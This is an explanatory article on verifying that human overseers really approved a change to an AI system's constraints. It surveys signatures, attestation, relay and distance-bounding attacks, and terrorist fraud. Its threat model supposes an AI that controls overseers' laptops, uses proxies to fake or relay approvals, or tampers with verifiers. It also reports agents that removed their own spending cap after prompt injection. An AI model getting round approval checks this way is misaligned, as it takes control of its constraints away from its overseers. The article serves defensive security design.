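# Proving that a human authorized a change to an AI system's constraints

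## What has to be proved, and how the proof can be faked

AI systems that send email, spend money or write software on someone's behalf work under constraints, which are the rules, permissions and training that limit what they may do. People often make *constraint changes*, usually for routine reasons such as a rule that blocks useful work. If an AI system could approve its own constraint changes, its constraints would hold only as long as it was willing to follow them. The procedure for changing a rule therefore matters as much as the rule, and it depends on evidence that the change came from an *overseer*, a person entitled to approve it.

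The simplest constraint change is an edit to the written instructions a model reads before it starts work. People can also edit permissions in the surrounding software, which allow or refuse an action whatever the model produces. *I-HITL*, a study of human approval for AI agents (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), gives two examples: a configuration file that bars a coding agent from a file of passwords, and a daily spending cap on an agent's digital wallet. Further training is also a constraint change, because it alters the numbers inside the model that produce its behaviour. An overseer can read an edited instruction in full before approving it, but nobody can read a training run that way, so the overseer approves a description of the data and the method instead.

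The wallet also shows how an approval step can fail. The payments company Circle requires a one-time code to change the spending cap, and emails the code to the account owner. Breckenridge and colleagues gave AI agents a wallet with a $10 cap, access to the owner's email, and the task of summarizing the mail. They then sent messages containing instructions aimed at the agent, an attack called prompt injection. They ran the attack 50 times per model. Agents using seven of the ten models removed their own cap at least once, but those using Anthropic's Claude models never did. The code that reached Circle was genuine, but it proved only that a person or program could read the owner's email.

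### One request, five overseers

As an example, a company's AI agent works under a rule file, now in version 12. One rule forbids the agent to install software without asking. A request arrives to loosen that rule in version 13, so that the agent may install anything from an approved list without asking. The change needs approval from any three of the company's five overseers, A to E. A *verifier*, a component run by the company, checks the evidence of approval and accepts or rejects it. An *enforcement point* should put the new file in place only after the verifier accepts the evidence. Each overseer reads and answers the request on a *platform*, here an ordinary laptop.

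The threat is that the AI may control those laptops. It could then choose what appears on A's screen, read what A types and send messages in A's name. It may also use a *proxy*, which is a program, device or person that acts for the AI while appearing to be an overseer.

Breckenridge and colleagues likewise assume an agent in full control of the platform. They point out that agents have already escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them, and that language models can find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems. The assumption is pessimistic, and the wallet attack required less control, but it is the right one for judging a proof of approval, because a method that works only on a laptop the agent doesn't control fails in the case that worries the overseers. They do assume that the agent cannot physically touch a device, although a determined person could build a machine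 to press buttons for it.

### Signatures, nonces and attestation

Most approval schemes start from a digital signature. The signer has two mathematically matched keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may hold. In most schemes, software reduces the message to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that the approved algorithms prevent anyone without the private key from making a valid signature on a different message. If someone changes one word of version 13 after A has signed it, the check fails.

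A signature doesn't expire on its own, though. Suppose A approves the looser rule in March and the overseers tighten it again in April. In May the AI could present the March signature again, and it would still verify. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms states that signatures don't protect against replay, the reuse of captured messages.

The usual remedy is a *nonce*, a value that never repeats under the same key. The verifier sends a fresh random nonce with each request, A's device signs the nonce together with the request, and the verifier rejects any answer that carries an old nonce. A correct answer shows that the signing took place after the verifier generated the nonce, but not who caused the signing or where.

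*Attestation* is signed evidence from hardware about which key it holds or which software it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the internet's main standards body, divides the work among three roles. An attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it against a policy, and a relying party acts on the result. In the running example, A might carry a small hardware security key. The manufacturer gives the device an attestation key, which the device uses to sign a statement that A's approval key was generated inside the device and that A cannot export it. The company's verifier checks that statement against the manufacturer's public key, and the enforcement point relies on the result.

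This matters most when the device itself checks the person. Many login devices compare the fingerprint or PIN locally, and the remote service never sees either one. The service therefore has to trust the device. Attestation gives it a reason to, but attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the device, or the process that installs its attestation key, can forge the evidence.

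### The ladder of claims

The sentence "a human authorized this" packs together at least eight claims. For the request to loosen the rule in version 12, they are:

1. **A key signed these bits.** The private key that matches A's public key produced a signature over the new file and a fresh nonce.
2. **The key sits in a known device.** It is inside the hardware that the company has on record for A, and the AI has no copy.
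3. **The device is here.** It is beside the terminal, or in the room, where the approval appears to take place.
4. **A living person used it.** Somebody pressed the button or gave the fingerprint, and a program did not do it alone.
5. **That person is the named overseer.** It was A, and not A's assistant or a thief.
6. **The person saw and meant this change.** A read the actual new rule and intended to approve it.
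7. **Enough such people agreed.** The claims about A also hold for at least two of B, C, D and E.
8. **The change applied is the change approved.** The enforcement point installs the version 13 that the overseers read.

Proving one of these claims does not prove the next, and some schemes don't need all of them. If A reads the request on a trustworthy screen at home and signs it there, A's distance from the office doesn't matter. Location matters when a system uses nearness as a proxy for something harder to check, usually that a person is physically present.

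A signature by itself establishes only the first claim. NIST separates checking the mathematics from validating the signature, which also requires assurance of who the signer is and that the signer held the private key at the time. Without that assurance, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and attribute it to the President of the United States, to use the standard's example. *Enrolment*, the step that ties a key or device to a named overseer, has to provide the assurance of identity. If the AI can interfere with enrolment, it can register its own key under A's name, and every later signature made with that key will pass.

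Even when a key is enrolled to the right person, a signature made with it does not prove that the person approved what was signed. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000), the security writer Bruce Schneier observed that he had signed thousands of electronic documents without ever doing the calculation himself. His computer did it, and he trusted it to sign the message he intended. A rogue program could show him one text and sign another. Moving the private key into a secure chip would not fix this, because the chip would still take its input from the same untrusted computer. Mathematics, he wrote, "cannot bridge the gap between me and my computer." On his account, a signature proves that the private key was in a computer when the calculation took place.

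Schneier's remedy was a small signing computer with its own screen and keyboard. This is close to what the field now calls a *trusted device*, which is outside the AI's control, shows a request to a person and signs the person's answer. Breckenridge and colleagues later proved that no approval protocol can be secure on an AI-controlled platform without some trusted party of this sort.

Their definition of success also shows how far up the ladder formal proof currently reaches. They call a protocol *approval-binding* if no one can produce an acceptable proof for a message unless the human received a request for that message and approved it. This covers much of the sixth claim, but not whether the person understood the request or even read it. The definition also leaves out the fifth claim, because Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the device is already linked to a particular person.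 They note that an overseer could hand the device to someone else, and argue that only a biometric check at every approval would prevent that.

The upper claims also depend on the difference between authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, while authorization settles whether policy allows the action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, stress that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for the specific action it is taking. A related problem is the confused deputy, a program that uses its own broad powers on behalf of someone who has no right to them. For instance, the company's software-update tool may have permission to overwrite the rule file. If it installs whatever file the AI gives it, the AI can change the rules without forging an approval.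 Surapani and colleagues favour checking each action at the moment of use, which for the rule file means checking the approval when the enforcement point replaces version 12.

### Relay: the chess player who knows no chess

In a *relay attack*, someone forwards genuine messages between two honest parties so that a distant device appears to be near. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces the idea to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. A player challenges two grandmasters to games by post, taking Black against the first and White against the second. The player copies the first grandmaster's opening move into a letter to the second, then copies the second's reply into a letter to the first, and so on. The grandmasters are therefore playing each other, and the player, who may know nothing about chess, either wins one game and loses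 the other or draws both.

An approval can be relayed in the same way. The verifier sends a nonce to what appears to be A's device. A proxy forwards it to the real device, somewhere else, and carries the signed answer back. Encryption does not stop this, because the proxy can forward encrypted messages without reading or altering them. The nonce does not help either, because it only blocks old answers and this one is new. Avoine and colleagues distinguish relays on these grounds from attacks that modify messages, which ordinary cryptography can catch.

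In a relay attack, the first two claims on the ladder are still true, because the key signed and it sits in A's device, but the third is false because the device is not here. The survey cites a working relay that the researcher Gerhard Hancke demonstrated against a contactless door-entry system, using a radio link with a range of 50 metres. Forwarding adds a delay, which *distance bounding* tries to detect.

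An attacker who also controls a display can trick a person into authorizing something they never saw. Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch showed this with British chip-and-PIN payment cards. A customer sees a small price and enters the correct PIN, while the card authorizes a much larger purchase elsewhere. The card, the customer and the PIN are all genuine, but the card is not where the purchase takes place, and the customer neither saw nor intended that purchase. For an overseer whose laptop is controlled by the AI, being deceived about what they are approving is more worrying than the false location.

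### Spoofing and collusion

*Spoofing* means presenting a false device, face, voice or screen as the real one. It undermines different claims on the ladder depending on what is false. A counterfeit device undermines the claim that the key sits in known hardware, and a synthetic face or voice undermines the claims that a living person took part and that the person was A. A false screen doesn't affect any of those claims, but it undermines the claim about what A saw.

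For faces and voices, NIST separates presentation attacks, which put something deceptive in front of a sensor, from injection attacks, which feed false data or media into the process. An AI that controls A's laptop controls the path from the camera to the verifier, so injection is the obvious concern. Requiring a button press is a partial defense, which NIST describes as a countermeasure against malicious software that would otherwise log an attacker in without the user's knowledge. If the button is on hardware the AI cannot operate, a press is good evidence that somebody acted, but it doesn't show what that person thought the button was for.

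*Collusion* is cooperation between a legitimate credential holder and the attacker, or among several approvers. The claims it can break depend on what the colluder gives away. If A lends the device to an assistant, the person using it is no longer the named overseer. If A gives the AI's software a copy of the key, no living person needs to be involved. A distant key holder may also help an accomplice pass a proximity check without handing over the key, an attack known as *terrorist fraud*.

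Breckenridge and colleagues write that a human might try to delegate approval to the agent out of laziness, or to let the agent act and blame it afterwards. They call a protocol *strong* if its guarantee holds even when the human tries this.

No such protocol can catch collusion by an overseer who understands the change. If A reads the looser rule on a screen that displays it accurately, knows it is dangerous and approves it anyway as a favour to the attacker, every claim about A on the ladder is true. The company is then protected by the requirement that two more overseers agree. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a US government security control that calls for two qualified people to approve selected system changes, suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion less likely. If A, B and C all colluded, the verifier would receive three genuine approvals and would correctly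 accept them under the company's own rule.

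## Distance bounding: detecting a relay by timing

*Distance bounding* detects a relay by the delay it adds. A verifier sends a challenge, times the reply, and calculates the maximum distance to the replying device, since no signal travels faster than light. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) presented the first concrete protocol, and many later ones build on it.

Researchers call the device under test the *prover*, which in the running example is A's security key. Suppose the company accepts approvals only in one room, where its verifier has a reader that does the timing. A successful check would then support the third claim on the ladder, that the device is here.

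### From a delay to a distance

The verifier starts a timer when it sends the challenge and stops it when the reply arrives. Call the total t_m. Part of that time, t_d, is how long the prover takes to work out its reply. The rest is travel time, out and back, so the distance is

d = c(t_m − t_d)/2

where c is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). If the reader measures 60 ns and the key needs 20 ns to respond, the signal spent 40 ns in flight and the key is at most 6 m away. Because the signal covers the distance twice, an error of 1 ns in the round trip shifts the result by about 15 cm.

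Round-trip timing requires only the verifier to have an accurate clock. A one-way measurement would need two synchronized clocks, and a dishonest prover could report a false arrival time. Other physical clues are easier to fake. If the verifier treats signal strength as a sign of nearness, an attacker can amplify the signal. Timing an ultrasound pulse doesn't work either, because the attacker can relay it by radio, which travels about a million times faster than sound.

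The calculation also depends on knowing t_d precisely. Avoine and colleagues consider a token that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a signature. If that time varies by only 0.1%, the round trip varies by 0.1 ms and the calculated distance by 15 km. (Their text prints 30,000 km, an arithmetic error.) A verifier that allowed for this variation could not tell a key in the room from one in the next town. Security chips inside computers have the same problem, discussed in the section on presence attestation.

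An ordinary signature therefore can't serve as the timed reply. Designers do the slow cryptography before or after the timed part and time only single-bit replies, which a very simple circuit can produce almost at once. Since anyone can guess one bit correctly half the time, the verifier repeats the exchange for n rounds.

### Mafia fraud and distance fraud

A relay attack against an honest, distant prover is called *mafia fraud*. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) traces the attack to a 1987 paper by Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, who pointed out that a relay would work against an identification protocol that the cryptographer Adi Shamir had claimed would stay secure even after a million runs in a Mafia-owned store.

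The 2015 paper also cautions that distance bounding detects unexpected delay rather than relaying itself. If the company's limit is 10 m and A's key is 4 m away in the next office, a fast enough relay could stay under the limit and pass.

In *distance fraud*, a dishonest prover works alone. For example, overseer E might sit in the car park and try to convince the verifier that E's device is in the approval room. If the device sends each reply before the challenge reaches it, the measured time shrinks. To prevent this, the correct reply has to depend on the challenge, so that a device that replies early has to guess. If E also has an accomplice in the room, the attack becomes terrorist fraud, which neither of the two protocols below can stop.

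### A commitment, then a signature

The version of Brands and Chaum's protocol that resists both mafia fraud and distance fraud begins with a slow setup phase. The prover picks n random bits, m_1 to m_n, and sends the verifier a *commitment* to them. With a commitment, the verifier can't read the bits yet, and the prover can't change them later.

The rapid exchange then runs for n rounds. In round i, the verifier sends a random challenge bit, c_i, and starts its timer. The prover combines c_i with its own secret bit, m_i, using XOR, which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. The prover immediately returns the result, r_i = m_i XOR c_i, and the verifier stops the timer.

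In the verification phase, which is not timed, the prover opens the commitment and signs the full list of challenges and replies. The verifier checks that the replies are consistent with the committed bits, that every round finished within the time limit, and that the signature is valid.

Suppose a proxy stands at the reader while A's key is across town. The proxy can't wait for the key's replies, because they would arrive too late. It could guess each reply, with a 1/2 chance of being right. It could also send the key made-up challenges in advance, learn the secret bits from the replies, and then answer the reader perfectly. But the key signs the challenges it received, so its signature matches the reader's list only if the proxy guessed every challenge correctly. Either method succeeds with probability (1/2)^n over n rounds, which is about 2.3 in ten billion for 32 rounds.

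The commitment guards against distance fraud. Without it, E's device could send random replies early and afterwards choose "secret" bits that make those replies look correct. Once E has committed to the bits, an early reply is right only if E guessed the challenge, and the chance of passing is again (1/2)^n.

### Two registers and no signature

*An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes a protocol designed for cheap contactless cards. The prover and the verifier share a secret key, K, instead of using a commitment and a final signature.

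During setup, the two sides exchange nonces. Each side feeds K and the nonces into a function whose output looks random to anyone without K. Both sides split the 2n-bit output into two n-bit lists, which the designers call registers. This step can take several milliseconds without affecting the measurement.

In the rapid exchange, each challenge bit selects the register the prover reads. If c_i is 0, the prover returns the i-th bit of the first register, and if c_i is 1, it returns the i-th bit of the second. It then discards the bit it didn't use. For example, if the registers begin 1001 and 0111, the challenges 0, 1, 0, 0 produce the replies 1, 1, 0, 1. The verifier has calculated both registers itself, so it can compare the replies and check the times without any further message.

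Without a final signature, a proxy can improve its odds by sending guessed challenges to A's key in advance. In half the rounds, it guesses the challenge correctly and obtains the bit it needs. In the other half, the key has already discarded the right bit, so the proxy has to guess the response, and it is right half the time. It therefore answers each round correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and all n rounds with probability (3/4)^n, which is about 1 in 10,000 for 32 rounds. The protocol would need 78 rounds to match the security of Brands and Chaum's with 32.

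Distance fraud also succeeds with probability (3/4)^n, but for a different reason. E's device knows both registers, which hold the same bit in about half the positions. It can answer early without risk at those positions, and it guesses at the others. Avoine and colleagues add that a dishonest prover with enough time before the rapid exchange may be able to produce registers that agree more often than chance, which improves the odds of success.

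The 1 in 10,000 chance is for a single attempt. A program can make many attempts, so the verifier must also limit the number of failed attempts. Radio noise will also corrupt some honest replies. If the verifier accepts up to two wrong bits out of 32, the proxy's chance against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol rises to about 1 in 150. Adding rounds lowers the chance again, and each takes little time because it sends only one bit in each direction.

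### Distance hijacking

For years, researchers judged distance-bounding protocols mainly by their resistance to mafia fraud, distance fraud and terrorist fraud. *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and Čapkun, 2017) describes a further attack, *distance hijacking*, in which a dishonest prover exploits an honest one who is nearby. Suppose D is at the company's terminal and E is at home. D's key carries out the rapid exchange, but E, without D's agreement, puts E's own identity into the slower messages around it. The verifier then accepts that E is where D is. If the company required its approvers to be in the room, E would pass that check because D was there.

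Cremers and colleagues list ten vulnerable protocols, including three versions of Brands and Chaum's. Those three are vulnerable because the timed replies come from random bits that don't identify anybody, and only the signature at the end shows whose key was used. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, every timed bit comes from the shared key, so D's replies would be wrong for E.

That protection can fail if a second distance-bounding protocol is running in the same place. Cremers and colleagues show that every such protocol, including Hancke and Kuhn's, can be hijacked this way. They also give repairs for Brands and Chaum's protocol and its relatives that need no extra messages or cryptographic operations. A company could therefore fix the basic weakness with little overhead, but it would still have to know what other ranging systems its overseers' devices respond to.

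### Relays against doors, cars and payment cards

Relays work outside the laboratory. Besides Hancke's door-entry relay, Avoine and colleagues cite a demonstration by Francillon, Danev and Čapkun against cars that unlock when the key is near. Others have built relays from ordinary phones with contactless chips, which can act as either the card or the reader. Avoine and colleagues noted in 2015 that ready-made devices for relaying car-key signals were already on sale online.

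In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) tested the payment-card relay from the previous section on a live terminal in a shop, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, and the transaction went through. Card systems at the time tolerated very long delays. The relay still worked when the researchers added three seconds, long enough for a signal to reach a card 450,000 km away, farther than the Moon, and return. The UK payments association said it knew of no criminal use of the technique, which Drimer and Murdoch thought was because easier frauds were available.

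A stricter time limit on the existing cards would not have solved the problem. Much of the exchange between card and terminal is predictable, so an attacker can collect responses ahead of time. The card also takes its clock signal from whatever reader it is in, and a false reader can run that clock slightly fast. Speeding up a 100 ms calculation by 1% saves a millisecond, which by the distance formula is enough to hide 150 km of distance.

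Drimer and Murdoch therefore adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to the wired contacts of a payment card and built a prototype. It used 64 rounds, which gives an attacker who guesses about a 1 in 100 million chance of success. They calculated that an attacker who exploited every weakness they had identified and sent signals at the speed of light would still have to be within about 6 m. The prototype simulated the card and terminal on a single chip and worked over lines of up to 2 m. A real card would need only a small amount of circuitry to run the protocol.

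This defence proves only to the terminal that the card is near. If the customer later disputes the payment, a bank or court has to trust that the terminal reported the timing correctly. Hancke and Kuhn state that their protocol likewise proves nothing to a third party who doesn't trust the verifier. For constraint changes, the reader and its timer must therefore be outside the AI's control. An AI that could rewrite the reader's software could make it report any distance, and an auditor could not repeat the measurement afterwards.

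The people paying for the upgrade were also not the ones at risk, because under UK practice at the time customers were liable for fraudulent payments made with a correct PIN. Drimer and Murdoch warned that a bank might keep accepting the old, vulnerable protocol wherever a terminal did not support the new one. An attacker does not need to defeat the new protocol as long as the verifier still accepts the old one.

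### Why the shape of the signal matters

The figures (1/2)^n and (3/4)^n assume that a bit arrives instantly. But a radio sends each bit, or small group of bits, as a *symbol*, a piece of waveform that takes time to transmit. An ordinary receiver listens to much of the symbol before identifying it. An attacker with better equipment may recognize it sooner and use the time saved to offset the relay's delay. Researchers call this early-detect/late-commit.

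Avoine and colleagues give the example of a receiver that decides the value of each symbol halfway through it, facing an attacker who can decide after a tenth of it. The attacker gains four tenths of the symbol's length. If a symbol lasts a microsecond, that is 400 ns, which takes 60 m off the calculated distance. Adding rounds doesn't help, because the attacker hasn't guessed a bit or broken any cryptography.

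Ordinary message formats have a similar weakness, because a dishonest prover can use the time taken by a header or extra bits for catching errors to prepare an early reply. In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006) showed that channels not designed for minimal delay endanger distance bounding. They recommended a signal that travels at close to the speed of light, a single short symbol for each challenge and each reply, and a protocol that tolerates errors without extra bits to correct them. Avoine and colleagues report a growing opinion that these principles are not fully achievable in practice, though designers can still use them to identify risks.

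A signal with a narrow bandwidth, meaning it occupies a small range of frequencies, generally has long symbols. As a rough rule, Hancke and Kuhn take a channel's distance resolution to be the speed of light divided by its bandwidth. A common type of contactless card has a data bandwidth of about 300 kHz, which gives a resolution of around a kilometre, even though such cards work only within centimetres of a reader. By the same rule, a 2 MHz channel resolves about 150 m and a 500 MHz channel about 60 cm. Receivers can estimate distance more finely by analysing the shape of the signal or averaging many measurements. This improves accuracy when everyone is honest, but it doesn't guarantee security against someone who deliberately alters the signal.

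### Ultra-wideband and Bluetooth

Phones and watches now serve as keys for physical locks, and many of these systems measure distance by radio. Three competing technologies do this, and they handle the symbol problem differently.

Ultra-wideband (UWB) spreads its signal over about 500 MHz and uses symbols only nanoseconds long, so an attacker who recognizes a symbol early can gain very little time. The symbols also follow a pseudo-random pattern that outsiders can't predict. Anliker, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions*, consider it infeasible to make such a signal appear to arrive early without knowing the pattern, provided the receiver favours security over reliability when it decides which faint signal arrived first. They discuss UWB only for comparison and base this judgement on the signal's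 design, since their experiments tested Bluetooth rather than UWB products.

Bluetooth's recent ranging system, Channel Sounding, can measure round-trip time over a channel only 2 MHz wide. Its symbols are long, and it relies on the receiver to detect signs of tampering. Early-detect/late-commit is difficult against it because the attacker needs a much cleaner signal than the legitimate receiver has and must react within a fraction of a symbol. Anliker and colleagues found attacks that avoid both requirements by altering the shape of the whole signal so that it seems to arrive early, without identifying any symbols.

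In simulation, one of these attacks reduced the distance measured by Bluetooth by up to 18 m, and the security checks in the Bluetooth specification had difficulty detecting it. The researchers built a prototype of the signal-altering circuit from off-the-shelf parts, which suggests that the attack is practical. If the 18 m figure holds for real devices, a key 20 m down the corridor could appear to be beside the company's reader. A reduction of that size could not hide a relay from across town, so Bluetooth timing may still be useful for ruling out distant devices, even if it can't reliably place a key in a particular room.

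### Wi-Fi's secure ranging modes

Since 2016, the Wi-Fi standard has included a way to measure distance by timing. The original version sends its time measurements without protection and uses publicly known waveforms, so an attacker can forge both. A 2023 amendment, IEEE 802.11az, authenticates the measurements and replaces the known waveforms with ones generated from a secret key. A later amendment, 802.11bk, allows channels of up to 320 MHz for greater accuracy and keeps the same protections.

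*Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (Antonijević, Etzlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how predictable the new waveforms are. In simulation, an attacker who had seen 80% of a symbol still could not reliably reconstruct the rest, as the designers intended, but correctly predicting even a short stretch would change the measured distance substantially. Reusing a waveform by mistake or leaking the key to the attacker removes the protection and makes it much easier to shorten the measured distance.

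On many networks the attacker can learn the key. People in a home or small office often share one Wi-Fi password. Under the older WPA2-Personal, anyone who knows the password and records a device joining the network can work out that device's session key. WPA3-Personal prevents this, but someone with the password can still set up an imitation access point, and the device will then measure its distance to that instead of the real one. The 2023 amendment also lets devices measure distance without joining a network, and in that mode neither side can be sure who the other is.

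If a device still accepts the old ranging mode, an attacker can avoid the secure one by interfering with the opening messages until both sides fall back to the old mode. Configuring the device to refuse the old mode prevents this downgrade, but the attacker can still block ranging altogether. For a constraint change, blocking is usually the safer failure because version 12 of the rule file stays in force. It is less safe if the overseers are urgently trying to tighten a rule.

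Antonijević and colleagues assume throughout that both devices are honest, because in Wi-Fi ranging each device reports its own timestamps. E's device could report false times to make E appear closer, so Wi-Fi ranging offers no defence against distance fraud.

The secure modes are also rare. Google's recent Nest access points and Pixel phones did not offer them, and the researchers found no sign of them when they tested a Pixel 9a. According to public information, only a few business-grade access points advertised support. The researchers also bought a development board whose manufacturer claimed full compliance with the 2023 amendment. The board protected the timing messages but lacked the secret waveforms, and the manufacturer said it had no plans to add them to that chip. One difficulty is that the transmitter has to go silent briefly between symbols, and existing radio hardware may need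 a redesign to do this.

The researchers advise against making Wi-Fi ranging the main safeguard for keyless entry or for any permission that depends on distance, but consider it suitable for uses such as indoor navigation. An organization that needs stronger assurance would have to give each device its own credentials, require the secure mode and refuse every fallback. The devices would also have to implement the secure waveforms, which few currently do.

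### What a nearby key proves

If the reader is honest, the radio uses very short symbols, and A's key passes with a limit of 3 m, the company knows that a device holding A's key is within 3 m of the reader. Radio can pass through walls, so the device could be in the office next door or on the floor above. Hancke and Kuhn point out that adding readers would narrow the area, because the device must be where all the readers' ranges overlap.

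The measurement would be the same whether the key was in A's hand, in a drawer or in a thief's pocket. The timed bits also contain nothing about the rule file, so a pass doesn't show what A approved. The payment cards that Drimer and Murdoch studied have the same limitation. Distance bounding can stop a terminal across town from charging the card, but the card has no screen, so its owner still depends on the terminal in front of them to show the right amount.

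An AI that controls A's laptop doesn't need a relay if A's key is plugged into the laptop. The key is a few centimetres away, so it would pass even the most accurate distance check available while signing a file that A has never seen.

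## When the key holder helps the attacker

Suppose overseer A is abroad when the request for version 13 arrives. In the company's approval room, overseers can read each change on equipment the AI doesn't control, and A's key has to pass the key reader's timing check. A relay from another country would be far too slow to pass, but A could help a proxy in the room answer the key reader on its own.

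In *terrorist fraud*, a key holder helps an accomplice pass the check. Under the exact definition, the help must let the accomplice pass once without giving them any advantage in later sessions, so handing over the key doesn't count. *Symbolic analysis of terrorist fraud resistance* (Debant, Delaune and Wiedling, 2019) gives the example of a worker who wants to let someone into their office just once while the worker is away.

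Against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the accomplice passes the nonces between A and the verifier, and A calculates the two registers and sends them to the accomplice. The accomplice then has both possible answers to every challenge and can reply instantly. The registers don't reveal the key, and they will be useless in the next session because it will use new nonces. Against Brands and Chaum's protocol, A sends the accomplice the committed bits in advance and afterwards signs the list of challenges and responses.

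Both attacks assume that A can get these values out of the device. If A's key only runs the honest protocol, A can only attempt an ordinary relay, which the timer detects. Researchers who study terrorist fraud usually assume that a dishonest prover can calculate anything the key allows. The section on proving approval through a computer the AI may control discusses keys that their owners can't hand over.

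### Making help cost the key

The usual defence is to design the protocol so that the key holder can't help effectively without revealing the key. In a modified version of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the second register is the first one XORed with the key. If the first register begins 1001 and the key begins 1110, the second register begins 0111. An accomplice who receives both registers can XOR them and recover 1110. Helping once therefore lets the accomplice impersonate the key holder indefinitely.

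*On Modeling Terrorist Frauds* (Vaudenay, 2013) explains how this change created a new weakness. An outsider who relays a session and alters one challenge can learn one bit of the key from whether the verifier still accepts. The Swiss-Knife protocol, by Kim, Avoine and colleagues, prevents this by having the device authenticate the whole exchange before the verifier announces a result.

Vaudenay credits Hancke with another way around the defence, which exploits the verifier's tolerance for radio noise. Suppose the protocol has 100 rounds and the verifier tolerates 10 wrong replies. A picks 20 positions and, at each, gives the accomplice a wrong bit in one of the two registers. The accomplice will answer about half of those rounds wrongly, and so passes slightly more than half the time. But XORing the registers now gives a key with 20 wrong bits, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets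 of 20 positions. If A uses the same positions every time, the accomplice gets the same faulty key each time.

Even without noise, the defence deters only someone who wants to keep the key. An overseer who is about to resign, or who trusts the accomplice completely, may not mind giving it away. Giving away the key defeats any protocol that identifies people by their keys, because the verifier can't tell two holders of the same key apart. A could also post the device to the accomplice and ask for it back later, and the device would genuinely pass the timing check.

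The defence also makes things worse for the company if A helps anyway. The AI's proxy then gets a working copy of A's key, which it can use on every later request until somebody notices, whereas under the original protocol it would get only one false proof of presence. The company is better off only if the prospect of losing the key stops enough overseers from helping.

### Defining a lasting advantage

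It is hard to prove either that a protocol resists terrorist fraud or that it doesn't. To prove that it doesn't, one must show that an accomplice can pass and that the accomplice learned nothing useful for a later attempt. Vaudenay compared two attempts to define this resistance precisely, each with a protocol designed to satisfy the definition.

Marc Fischlin and Cristina Onete's definition compares two experiments. In the first, the accomplice tries to pass with the key holder's help. In the second, a program receives everything the accomplice saw and attempts a new session without the key holder's help. The protocol is secure if some such program is at least as likely to pass as the accomplice was.

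To meet this standard, their protocol includes a second mode that honest devices never use. In this mode, the verifier may accept someone who has only an approximate copy of a secret, with a probability that falls as the number of errors rises. Help that let an attacker succeed once can therefore let them succeed again, even if the key holder added errors. However, an outsider can also use this mode by guessing. Vaudenay calculated that, with 144 rounds of which 90% must be correct, the mode raises the chance of a successful mafia fraud from about 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 260,000.

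Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay give the other definition. If the key holder's help lets an accomplice pass with probability at least γ, then an attacker who collects what accomplices learn, possibly over several sessions, must later be able to pass without help with probability at least γ′. The same researchers' SKI protocols use three possible challenges instead of two, and the answer to the third combines both registers with a bit derived from the key. Each time the key holder helps an accomplice pass, one such bit leaks, and enough of these bits reveal the whole key.

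This deterrent is weaker for constraint changes than it first appears, because A needs to help only once to get the looser rule approved, and helping once under SKI gives away very little of A's key. The protocol counts as resistant under the definition because helping repeatedly would eventually be ruinous for A.

Vaudenay also calculated how many rounds each protocol needs to keep an attacker's chance below about one in a million, again with 90% of replies correct. Fischlin and Onete's protocol needs 163. SKI needs 76 against an outsider, 163 against distance fraud and 531 against collusion. Vaudenay judged that neither offered good security with practical settings.

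### Which protocols passed

Two research efforts in 2019 used software to check many protocols at once. Both used symbolic models, which treat cryptography as unbreakable and replace the many one-bit rounds with a single challenge and reply. A program can then search for attacks that follow from the protocol's logic.

Toro Pozo (2019), in *Computational and symbolic analysis of distance-bounding protocols*, uses the concept of *post-collusion security*, also published that year in a paper with Mauw, Smith and Trujillo-Rasua. A protocol has this property if its guarantees hold again in sessions that begin after the collusion has ended and all earlier sessions have finished. This is usually desirable, but a protocol that resists terrorist fraud must behave differently. Any help that produces one false proof of nearness must also leave later sessions insecure, so that the key holder has a reason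 to refuse.

Debant and colleagues use a similar definition, but had to account for the unlimited number of ways a key holder might help. They proved that, for a broad class of protocols, one strategy leaks the least. Just before the timed exchange, the key holder sends the accomplice the largest pieces of the reply that don't depend on the challenge. If even this help lets the accomplice pass again later, so will any other effective help, which means the software has to check only this strategy. They also proved that it is enough to check a single arrangement of at most four participants.

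The main results are as follows.

| Protocol | Terrorist fraud | Other attacks found | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands and Chaum | Fails | Distance hijacking | Toro Pozo |
| Hancke and Kuhn | Fails | None | Both |
| Swiss-Knife | Resists | None | Both |
| Reid and colleagues; DBPK | Resists | None | Toro Pozo |
| SKI | Resists | None (mafia fraud only tested) | Debant and colleagues |
| TREAD, public-key version | Resists | Mafia fraud | Both |
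| TREAD, shared-key version | Resists | Distance hijacking | Both (hijacking: Toro Pozo) |
| PaySafe, PayPass, MIFARE Plus | Fails | Distance fraud and hijacking | Toro Pozo |

In all, Toro Pozo found 19 protocols or variants vulnerable to terrorist fraud, and only three that resisted every attack tested: Swiss-Knife, DBPK and the protocol by Reid and colleagues. Resistance to terrorist fraud means little by itself. An outsider can defeat the public-key version of TREAD without help, so a key holder's help adds nothing, and the protocol counts as resistant. Debant and colleagues proved that, in their model, any protocol vulnerable to mafia fraud counts as resistant to terrorist fraud.

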